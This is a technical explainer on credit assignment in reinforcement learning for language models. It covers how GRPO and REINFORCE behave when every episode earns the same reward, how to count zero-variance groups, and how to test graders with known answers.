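# Credit assignment and self-improvement when every reinforcement learning episode earns the same reward

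## How reinforcement learning turns rewards into credit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, large language models. The reward often arrives only after a long run of actions, so the program must work out which of them were responsible. This problem is called credit assignment. The usual methods begin by comparing attempts that earned more with attempts that earned less, so they work poorly when every attempt earned the same.

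Suppose a language model is being trained on this problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5? There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, and 66 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. The model writes eight answers. One uses this method but gets the last subtraction wrong and gives 477. Two don't subtract the overlap (533), one subtracts it twice (401), one counts only the overlap (66), one is a guess of 500, and two reach the length limit before giving a number. A program compares each final number with 467 and gives all eight answers a reward of 0. Training a model on rewards from this kind of automatic check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

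A teacher reading these eight pages would know to encourage the near miss over the guess. The learning algorithm has the same pages, but it uses the text only to compute how to make each answer more or less likely. It relies on the reward to choose between the two, and because all eight rewards are zero, it has no basis for favoring the near miss.

### From reward to update

Each of the eight answers is an episode, one complete attempt at a task from start to final reward. An episode sampled for training is also called a rollout. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the neural network itself. The return is the total reward from a given point to the end of the episode.

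In language-model training the reward is usually sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the typical setup, in which the last token of the whole episode receives the reward and every earlier token receives zero. The return is then the same whichever token one starts counting from. Jang (2026) showed in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that the basic update is therefore the same whether one treats each token as a separate action or the whole answer as a single action.

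That basic update is a policy gradient, a method that changes the policy in proportion to the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken. The classic version is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. In current notation, for an episode of $T$ steps with a single reward $R$ at the end, it reads

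$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action $a_t$ it took in situation $s_t$. Each gradient in the sum is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The baseline $b$ is a reference value subtracted from the reward $R$. The difference, $R-b$, is the advantage, which measures how much better this episode did than the baseline. Its size determines how far the parameters move, and its sign determines whether they move along the gradient or against it.

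To see what the baseline does, suppose the model's only choice is whether to subtract the overlap, and a single logistic parameter currently sets the probability of subtracting at 0.2. Subtracting always earns 1 and not subtracting always earns 0. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.8 when the model subtracts and −0.2 when it doesn't. Leaving out the factor of $\alpha$, with the baseline at the average reward of 0.2, a success moves the parameter by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A failure moves it by −0.2 × −0.2 = 0.04, which is also towards subtracting, because it makes the failed option less likely. With no baseline, a success moves the parameter by 0.8 and a failure doesn't move it. The average movement is 0.16 either way, but the variance with the baseline is only a little over half as large.

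This agrees with a general result that Williams proved. If the baseline does not depend on the actions taken and all parameters share one learning rate, the average update points along the gradient of the expected reward. A single update can still point almost anywhere. Williams conceded that the theorem gives no guidance on which baseline to choose.

### A baseline made of other answers

For some years the standard choice in language-model training was to learn the baseline with a second network, as in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The second network is typically about as large as the model in training, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one earns a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave both reasons for dropping it. The replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and uses their average reward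 as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The original GRPO experiments drew 64 answers per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model; neither of these comes from the reward. DeepSeek was still using GRPO in 2026, to train the specialist models behind its V4 series.

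Now take a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625, which average to 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

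The four advantages sum to zero, as the advantages in a group always do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a GRPO advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others for the same prompt, and that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A lone success gets an advantage of +1.73 in a group of four, +2.65 in a group of eight, and +7.94 in a group of 64. A correct answer's advantage therefore grows as success becomes rarer, but when no answer succeeds, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so all the advantages come out as zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The eight answers about multiples of 3 and 5 are an example of what practitioners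 call a zero-variance group.

### Two meanings of "uniform"

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. In the group of four, every token of the successful answer gets +1.73, including any pointless detour, and every token of a failed answer gets −0.58, including a correct count of the multiples of 3. Uniform credit predates GRPO. Williams wrote that REINFORCE on whole episodes works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and found it especially slow. The problem is even more obvious for agents, meaning models that work through many rounds of tool calls. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a group-relative advantage can rank a successful episode above failed ones but cannot separate the useful tool calls from the harmful ones inside it.

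This crude rule works because episodes differ. Suppose the four answers have equal length and all open with the same line, "There are 333 multiples of 3". That line receives one push of +1.73 and three of −0.58, which cancel. The line that subtracts 66 appears only in the successful answer, so it keeps its +1.73. Over many groups, the pushes on what successes and failures share tend to cancel, leaving the pushes on what distinguishes them.

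The drawback is noise, which increases with length. Jang breaks the variance of the update into one term per token and one covariance term per pair of tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs, and an episode of 100,000 tokens has about five billion, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length.

"Uniform" can describe credit spread evenly within an episode, as above, but the term uniform rewards means that rewards are identical across the episodes being compared. Either can occur without the other. The group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 has even credit within each answer but different rewards between answers. Eight wrong answers have uniform final rewards, but a scorer that marked each reasoning step could still give their steps unequal credit; *DeepSeekMath* tried a version of GRPO with step scores of this kind. Learning stops when even credit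 is combined with uniform rewards, because even credit depends on differences between episodes to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

### Finding a better outcome and explaining it

None of the eight answers reached 467. Getting one that does requires exploration, the search for behaviour that leads to a different outcome. In plain REINFORCE and GRPO, exploration comes only from the randomness of the policy. If the model has a one in a thousand chance of writing a correct answer, a group of eight will contain a correct answer less than 1% of the time.

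Credit assignment begins once an episode has produced a different outcome. The question is then whether the subtraction, the tidier layout or luck made the difference. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) defines the problem as working out, from limited experience, how much an action affects what happens later. Its simplest example is a small maze in which the first move alone determines whether the agent reaches the reward. An agent that has reached the reward, but now reinforces all its later moves as strongly as the first, has a credit problem. If the agent has never reached the reward, it has an exploration problem, and a better rule for dividing up the final reward won't help because there is no reward to divide.

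Uniform success can leave credit just as undetermined as uniform failure. Zhang (2026) proves this by construction in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. A simple illustration is a server that is cold half the time and warm half the time, with agent logs that do not record which. The agent happens to refresh a cache exactly when the server is cold, and every episode succeeds. In one possible case, refreshing always works and skipping the refresh would fail on a cold server, so refreshing raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%. In another, skipping always works and refreshing would fail on a warm server, so refreshing lowers the chance from 100% to 50%. Both cases produce the same logs, so no analysis of those logs can establish even whether refreshing helped or hurt. Putting the server back into the same state and trying both actions would establish this.

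### From Minsky to agents

According to Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated learning from reward in a neural network on a digital computer in 1954, the year Marvin Minsky described an analog version in his doctoral thesis. In 1961 Minsky wrote the classic statement of the credit assignment problem: "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", and the credit has to be divided among them. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen later rewordings of the problem and find agreement on the informal idea but little discussion of what credit is mathematically. Williams published the standard formula in 1992. According to Zhang, researchers applied it to language models in three waves: first training on human preferences, with single responses of around 500 tokens; then reasoning, with automatic checks of the final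 answer; and since 2024, agents that act over many turns.

Episodes have grown much longer, though some are still short. In *PocketRL* (2026), the starting models used roughly 1,100 tokens per maths answer, and training cut that to between 590 and 680. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports about 12,100 tokens per answer on a set of reasoning puzzles before training and 7,700 after. On hard competition mathematics, Zhang puts the average for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 23,000. Agents' episodes can be much longer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) averaged 23 reasoning steps and visited more than 200 web addresses per task. In one setup that Zhang cites, agents fixing software bugs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. *FC-SWE* (2026) lets a software-engineering agent interact with its environment up to 100 times per attempt. Training can also lengthen episodes. Yang,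 Wang and colleagues (2026) describe research agents that make more tool calls as reinforcement learning proceeds, with some episodes passing 256,000 tokens.

Longer episodes can make uniform rewards more common, as well as adding noise. Suppose a task requires every turn to go right, and each turn independently does so 95% of the time. With 30 turns, all the episodes in a group of eight fail about one time in seven. With 100 turns, this happens 95% of the time. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the true rates will be lower, but they should still rise with length.

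Every episode can earn the same reward for three reasons. The task may be too hard for the current policy, so every episode fails. The policy may have become good enough that every episode succeeds, so the reward no longer separates a sound solution from a lucky one. Or the grader may give the same score whatever the quality of the behaviour, like a checker that rejects "467" because the number is not inside a box. All zeros in the training log fit the first and third causes equally well, and all ones fit the second and third.

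## What an update does when every episode earns the same reward

Whether every episode fails, every episode succeeds or the grader can't distinguish good episodes from bad ones, the learning algorithm receives the same reward, $c$, for each episode. A constant reward contributes nothing to the policy gradient when averaged over all the episodes the policy could sample. But a training run uses only one sequence of samples. Some algorithms leave the policy unchanged at every update, while others change it each time in directions that would cancel only over many runs.

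### Why a constant reward cancels on average

Take one prompt and let $y$ range over every answer the policy could write. Leaving out the learning rate, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=c\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}=c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=c\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one whatever the parameters are, so raising some means lowering others. If every answer earns the same reward, these changes cancel and the expected update is zero. Williams used the same identity to prove that subtracting a baseline, which is equivalent to adding a constant reward of the opposite sign, does not bias the update.

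The argument also holds for each token, because the probabilities of the next token sum to one at every position. It applies to agents too, because the probability of a tool's output given the agent's call does not depend on $\theta$, even if the output is random. It also holds separately for each prompt, because the policy does not choose its prompts. The average update is therefore still zero if every answer to the easy prompts earns 1 and every answer to the hard prompts earns 0.

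The proof that the expected gradient is zero assumes that the reward is the same for every answer the policy *could* write, not just for the answers in the training log. If a model with a one in a thousand chance of success fails eight times, the true gradient is small but not zero, even though all eight rewards are equal.

The samples also have to come from the policy in training. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, but the software samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. It then samples A 69% of the time, and with a reward of 1 the average push on A's score is 0.69 − 0.60 = 0.09. In this case, a constant reward systematically sharpens whatever preference the model already had.

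Finally, every episode needs the same weight, but some losses divide each answer's contribution by its length. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives short answers with positive advantages too much influence over the opening tokens. With no baseline, dividing by length makes a constant reward of 1 act as a reward of 1/length, so the average update makes answers shorter. A constant reward of −1 makes them longer.

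### What each algorithm does with a single batch

The baseline determines how much of the constant survives into the update.

| Method | Baseline | Advantage when every reward is $c$ | Effect of one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | average of the group | 0 | none |
| Leave-one-out | average of the group's other answers | 0 | none |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 0 | $c$ | strengthens the sampled answers if $c>0$, weakens them if $c<0$, does nothing if $c=0$ |
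| REINFORCE, running average | recent rewards | shrinks towards 0 | fades out |
| Actor-critic methods such as PPO | a learned prediction | depends on the prediction error | fades out as the prediction improves |

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a useful quantity to monitor during a GRPO run, the share of prompts whose rewards vary at all within the group. A group's advantages are all zero only if its rewards are exactly equal, because dividing by the standard deviation turns even a difference of a thousandth into full-sized advantages.

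The running average stops the drift only after a delay. In the version Williams describes, the baseline moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest reward after every episode. If the baseline starts at 0, every reward is 1, and the fraction is 0.1, the advantages are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. The policy therefore gets the equivalent of ten full-strength, uninformative updates before the drift dies away.

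If all the prompts share one running average as a baseline, the policy may never stop moving. Suppose it always succeeds on 40% of the prompts and always fails on the rest. The baseline stays around 0.4, so throughout training every answer to a solved prompt gets an advantage of about +0.6 and every answer to an unsolved one gets about −0.4. These advantages don't distinguish better answers to a prompt from worse ones.

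The reward scale also matters. With no baseline, a grader that gives 0 for failure leaves an all-failing policy unchanged, while one that gives −1 makes the actions it just took less likely, even though the average gradient is the same in both cases.

### Two updates by hand

The smallest case has two actions, A and B, and a softmax policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, called a logit. *Small steps no more* (2025) gives the REINFORCE update without a baseline. The sampled action's logit rises by the product of the step size, the reward and one minus that action's probability. Every other logit falls by the product of the step size, the reward and its own action's probability.

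Both logits start at 0, so actions A and B each have a probability of 0.5. Both actions always earn a reward of 1, and the step size is 1. If the policy samples A, A's logit rises to 0.5 and B's falls to −0.5, which raises A's probability to 0.73. If it samples B, the changes are reversed. The expected logit of A after the update is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0, the same as before, but in every run the policy now gives a probability of 0.73 to whichever action it happened to sample.

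At the second step, the policy samples A again with probability 0.73. A's logit then rises by only 0.27, to 0.77, which gives a probability of 0.82. With probability 0.27, the policy samples B instead. B's logit then rises by 0.73, A's drops to −0.23, and A's probability falls to 0.39. The more probable action therefore usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, but its average logit is again unchanged, at 0.73 × 0.77 + 0.27 × (−0.23) = 0.5.

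The average probability of A falls from 0.731 to about 0.706. The zero-gradient proof applies to the parameters, and the average probability can change even when the average change in the logits is zero.

### Locking on and wandering

Whether such a learner gets stuck on one action depends on how fast repeating that action lowers the other's probability. An older rule, linear reward-inaction, lowers it very fast. After a reward, the rule moves the chosen action's probability a fixed fraction of the way to 1, and without a reward it changes nothing. Williams showed that this rule is also a form of REINFORCE with a baseline of zero, where the parameter is the probability.

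*When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) describes the rule as a way for shareholders to split a fund between two traders. Each day the shareholders check one trader, picked with a probability equal to his share of the fund. If he did outstandingly well, he takes over a fixed fraction of what the other manages. When the two traders are equally good, the expected change in each share is zero. Yet if the fraction stays the same every day, one trader ends up with the whole fund. Each trader's chance of this equals his starting share, so one who starts with 30% of the fund has a 30% chance of getting all of it.

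The learner can settle on one action quickly. Suppose there are two actions that always earn 1, and each update moves the chosen action's probability halfway to 1. The probability of the first action chosen rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and if the learner keeps choosing it, to 0.875, 0.94 and so on. The chance that the learner never tries the other action is the product of these probabilities from 0.75 onward, about 58%.

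The softmax rule takes smaller steps as the probability of one action approaches 1. In the example above, after $n$ samples of A in a row, B still has a probability of about $1/(2n)$, which is 0.5% after a hundred samples. These probabilities add up to infinity as the run continues, so the rule eventually samples B. A single sample of B raises its probability from 0.5% to about 3.5%. *Small steps no more* proves more generally that, with any finite number of actions and any constant step size, the rule samples at least two actions infinitely often.

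The same paper proves that the rule converges to the best action, but it assumes that no two actions have the same average reward and leaves ties as an open problem. When rewards are uniform, all actions are tied. For two actions, a standard result about fair games (martingales) covers this case. The difference between the two logits has an expected change of zero and never moves by more than 2 in one step, and any such process either settles at a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. It cannot settle here, because the steps do not shrink to zero near any finite value. So in the long run the policy gives A a probability near 1, later gives B a probability near 1, and keeps switching between them forever.

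Training runs are too short to show the whole cycle, and the part they show looks much like the policy locking on to one action. In the example, about one run in ten picks the same action in all of its first hundred samples. A learning rate that decays fast enough can also freeze the policy wherever it is.

The size of the drift depends heavily on the step size. With a step of 0.01 instead of 1, the typical run takes on the order of 10,000 updates to drift from 0.5 to about 0.73 or 0.27. If A earned 1 and B earned 0, the average movement would bring A's probability to 0.73 in about 220 updates. Averaging over many samples per update weakens the drift further. Drift under constant rewards should therefore be slow compared with real learning in a well-tuned language-model run. It becomes a concern with large steps, small batches or very long stretches without a signal.

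### How the baseline decides whether a learner commits

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied the same effect when rewards differ, in *Beyond variance reduction*. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat most of the choices it samples, good or bad, which they call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the learner usually becomes less likely to repeat its latest choice.

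The paper's main experiment shows that variance reduction, the usual explanation for baselines, can't fully explain their effect. Its three actions have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy chooses the best one only about 0.6% of the time. The experiment compares two baselines equally far above and below the one that minimizes variance, so their updates are equally noisy. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some with the lower baseline got stuck on the second best.

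These experiments used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each step by the probability of the sampled action. This matters in practice because researchers often interpret PPO as a version of it, as *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) notes. A second experiment used two actions worth 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of −1, which is the same as adding 1 to both rewards. The share of runs that ended on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size grew. Adding a constant that carries no information about which action is better was enough to make these runs fail, even though the rewards clearly distinguished the two actions.

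Chung and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that a learner repeats the worse action forever. The bound is 38% when the step size is 0.5 and the better action starts with a probability of 27%. It depends on the advantage of the repeated action but not on that of the other action, so it applies unchanged to uniform rewards. If both actions earn 1 and there is no baseline, at least 38% of runs never try the action that started at 27%.

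Mei and colleagues measure this effect with a committal rate. If a learner is forced to sample one action forever and the total probability of the other actions shrinks like $1/t^{\alpha}$ after $t$ steps, its committal rate for that action is $\alpha$. The plain softmax rule has a rate of 1, which matches the $1/(2n)$ above. The natural policy gradient has an infinite rate because it shrinks the other probabilities exponentially. Mei and colleagues also prove that a learner is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

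A low rate doesn't guarantee learning. Mei and colleagues mention a learner that never changes its parameters, so it has a rate of 0 and passes the test without learning anything. GRPO behaves this way for as long as its rewards stay uniform. Mei and colleagues also describe a learner whose baseline exceeds every reward. It never settles on an action, because each update makes the action it just took less likely. A run in which every episode fails does the same if its baseline is still high from earlier rewards, until the baseline comes down. The policy is only avoiding what it did last, though this can look like healthy exploration.

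A later paper, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), proves that the natural policy gradient does reach the best action if the step size is suitable and the baseline is the policy's own expected reward. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive. Variance cannot explain the difference, because it is unbounded with or without the baseline. When every reward equals $c$, the expected reward is also $c$, so this baseline removes the drift.

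All of these results concern a handful of actions and exact softmax tables, whereas a language model shares its parameters across billions of possible answers, so the mechanism is more likely to carry over than the percentages. In practice, the drift does harm later, when rewards start to differ again, because it can slow learning. In the two-action case, learning speed is proportional to the product of the two probabilities. If drift has pushed the better action down to 0.5%, the first useful updates are about fifty times weaker than from an even start.

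### Training on everything the model writes

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of example texts. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares its gradient with the policy gradient and finds that they differ only in the source of the text and the reward that multiplies the gradient. If the model writes the text and every text gets a reward of 1, the two gradients are identical. A developer who samples answers from a model, keeps them all and fine-tunes the model on them is therefore running REINFORCE with a constant reward, and the expected effect of the first step is zero.

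Training a model on its own output has often worked, but the successful methods filter that output. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists several, including STaR and ReST, and treats them as fine-tuning weighted by reward, where answers with a positive reward stay in the data and the rest are dropped. The filter therefore determines the reward, and if it keeps every answer, every answer gets the same reward.

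*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such training moves the model towards a distribution in which the probability of each answer is its current probability times its average reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose correct answers have a probability of 20% and earn 1, while all others earn 0.5. The target for correct answers is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 33%. If every answer earns the same reward, the target is 20%, which is already the model's current probability. Taking many gradient steps before drawing new samples doesn't help, because on average the extra steps only pull the model back to the distribution that produced the samples.

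That result assumes an unlimited number of samples. With only eight, a model that fitted them exactly would give no probability to any other answer. If this were repeated, the chance that two fresh answers differ would fall by one eighth per round on average, so about half of the variety would be gone after five rounds. Real fine-tuning stops far short of an exact fit, so variety falls more slowly, but it still falls. *SRFT* (2025) reports that entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are, drops rapidly when a model learns from its own attempts. Its rewards did distinguish right from wrong, so part of that drop is the model concentrating on correct answers, which is desirable.

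A model can learn from imitating its own outputs when they come from a different distribution. In self-distillation, for example, the model writes outputs with extra context, then learns to produce them without it.

Penalizing every answer is more dangerous than imitating every answer, because an answer's log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* warns that training can fail catastrophically when it keeps pushing down the probability of a fixed set of bad answers. This happens when every answer in a batch fails and is graded −1, with no baseline and many training steps per batch.

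### What else can still move the weights

A run can change the model even when the reward gradient is zero on every prompt. Most training losses include terms that don't depend on the reward, and once the reward is constant, only those terms are left to optimize.

The penalty for leaving the reference model pulls the policy back towards an earlier version of itself. Fontana and colleagues compare ten GRPO-style losses: four keep the penalty, one has an entropy-based term instead, and five have neither. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so there is no pull. Later, during a long stretch of uniform rewards, the penalty can gradually undo what the model has learned. It improves the model only where the reference was better.

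**An entropy bonus** rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly. This counteracts the loss of variety described above and may help the model find an answer that earns a different reward. But it raises the probability of nonsense as readily as that of a good idea. The bonus is largest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, so with nothing to oppose it, it would push the policy toward gibberish.

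AdamW, the standard optimizer for these methods, applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a thousand updates shrink the weights by about 0.01%. The decay doesn't depend on the quality of the episodes, and at these settings it is too small to explain a visible change.

**Momentum.** AdamW also moves the weights along an average of recent gradients, so they keep moving for a while after the gradient reaches zero. Fontana and colleagues prove this for the case where clipping, which limits how far the policy may move, has reduced the reward gradient to zero. The mechanism is the same when uniform rewards make the gradient zero. If the gradient was steady until then, the common momentum setting of 0.9 produces leftover movement equal to roughly nine ordinary steps. This movement favours quality to the extent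 that the earlier rewards did.

AdamW can amplify the other terms when the reward gradient disappears. It divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which is why, as Fontana and colleagues show, multiplying all rewards by ten changes almost nothing when there is no penalty. If only a weak penalty or entropy bonus remains, the optimizer scales it up towards steps of normal size as the earlier, larger gradients fade from its running average. A coefficient that seemed too small to matter alongside a working reward can then determine the direction of training.

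In PPO, a value network supplies the baseline, and its errors affect the advantage even when every episode earns the same reward. If the advantage is simply the final reward minus the prediction made before the action, these errors average out, as with any other baseline. But PPO often uses a different estimate, which compares the predictions before and after an action. Suppose the value network predicts 0.1 before the model subtracts the overlap and 0.3 afterwards. The subtraction gets a positive advantage of 0.2 even though the answer goes on to fail, and later tokens get a negative advantage when the prediction drops to 0. The value network can therefore favour good steps for a time if it learned something true while rewards still varied, or bad steps just as strongly if it learned something false. The effect fades as the network learns to predict the constant reward. If the policy and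 value networks share layers, training the value prediction also changes the policy directly.

**Other prompts.** Every prompt in a batch updates the same weights, so a model can improve on a problem it has always failed by learning from another problem where the rewards differed. This is the only item here that uses a current reward signal, so it is the only one that should directly favour better answers. But the signal comes from the other prompts, and what the model learns from them may not suit this problem. Learning to subtract overlaps on easier counting problems should help with multiples of 3 and 5, while learning to answer briefly could hurt. When fewer prompts in a batch have differing rewards, their influence depends more on a handful of examples, because AdamW scales the smaller gradient back up along with its noise.

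## Finding out why the rewards are equal

The remedy for equal rewards depends on their cause. A model that fails every problem may need easier problems, and one that solves every problem may need harder ones, but neither change helps if the grader is broken. The average reward can look normal even when half of the groups contribute nothing to training, so the diagnosis starts by counting zero-variance groups, in which every episode earns the same reward.

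### Counting zero-variance groups

Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and GRPO draws $G$ independent answers. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Only one of these can happen at a time, so the two probabilities add up:

$$P(\text{zero variance})=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
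|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.008 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

A model that solves a problem nine times in ten gets no signal from 43% of its groups of eight attempts, the same share as a model that solves it one time in ten.

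The rate for a whole training set is the average of this formula over its prompts, which can be far higher than the formula's value at the average success rate. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 37,970 competition-style maths problems. The model's success rate on them was 39%. If every problem had that success rate, only 2% of groups of eight would have zero variance, but the measured share stayed at about 48% over 1,000 updates. It was this high because many problems had success rates far from the average. Before training, the model failed 34.3% of the problems in all eight attempts and solved 17.1% in all eight.

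The share of groups whose rewards are all equal falls only slowly as groups get larger. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated this share for 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each.

| Share of zero-variance groups | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=32$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koyluoglu, measured in training | 62% | 48% | 37% | 31% | – |
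| Bay and Yearick, from recorded success rates | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Llama failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of these problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%. Bay and Yearick treat these 11.2% as giving no learning signal at any group size. That claim is too strong, because a model with a 1% success rate fails 64 times in a row more than half the time.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage collapse rate as the share of groups whose reward standard deviation is below a tiny threshold, such as $10^{-6}$. The paper reports rates between 28% and 45% for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The usual loss and accuracy curves don't show this rate, but logging it takes almost no extra computation because GRPO already computes the standard deviation.

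Across 245 runs, the rate of zero-variance groups early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. But the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can all affect both the rate and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show how much accuracy would improve if the rate fell. Koyluoglu tested a method that picks problems likely to give mixed rewards. The share of zero-variance groups it removed had no correlation with the gain in accuracy, though the margin of error is wide because there were only ten configurations. The rate is best used as a warning, since lowering it doesn't guarantee a better model.

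The log should count all-fail and all-success groups separately, because they call for opposite changes. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of problems were all-fail in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports the opposite case in agents that operate phone apps. Rewards varied widely within groups before training, but afterwards many groups had almost no variance, especially those with an average reward close to 1. Bay and Yearick also saw the share of zero-variance groups rise in a simulation of 6,000 prompts as the simulated policy mastered more of them, so a rising share can be a sign of success.

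The count also needs to include every group the model generates. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards zero-variance groups and draws new ones until the batch is full. In Koyluoglu's DAPO run, none of the groups used for training had zero variance, but the software had discarded half of the groups the model generated.

### Testing the grader

Checking the grader before the task's difficulty makes sense, because a broken grader also makes tests of difficulty unreliable. The check requires answers already known to be right or wrong. For the problem about multiples of 3 and 5, the right answers could include 467 in a box, 467 in a plain sentence and a full solution that ends in 467. The wrong ones could include 477, 533 and an empty answer. Near misses are more useful than nonsense, because a grader that accepts any number in a box would still reject nonsense.

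Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing a reference solution for each task, meaning a known working output that passes every grader. The guide is about testing agents, but graders do the same job in training. One of its examples comes from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can write a correct script and still fail. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than the model is to be incapable. This inference is weaker for a small model, because there are more tasks it can't do.

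For an agent, the reference solution should run in the same environment as the model's own attempts, with the same tools and time limits. Checking only the finished output would not reveal a tool that always returns an error.

Two rates summarize the results. The true-positive rate is the share of good answers that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that it accepts. Youden's index, $J$, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect grader has $J=1-0=1$. A grader that rejects everything has $J=0-0=0$, and one that accepts everything has $J=1-1=0$. A grader that tosses a coin also has $J=0.5-0.5=0$, but its rewards vary, so the count of zero-variance groups doesn't reveal the problem. Testing the grader on known answers therefore detects random rewards as well as constant ones.

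Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ does to GRPO. In their simplified model, the probability $b$ of a bad answer changes over time at the rate

$$\dot b=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, bad answers become rarer. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, the average change is zero. (With a grader that always gives the same score, $\sigma$ is zero too, and GRPO makes no update.) Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below.

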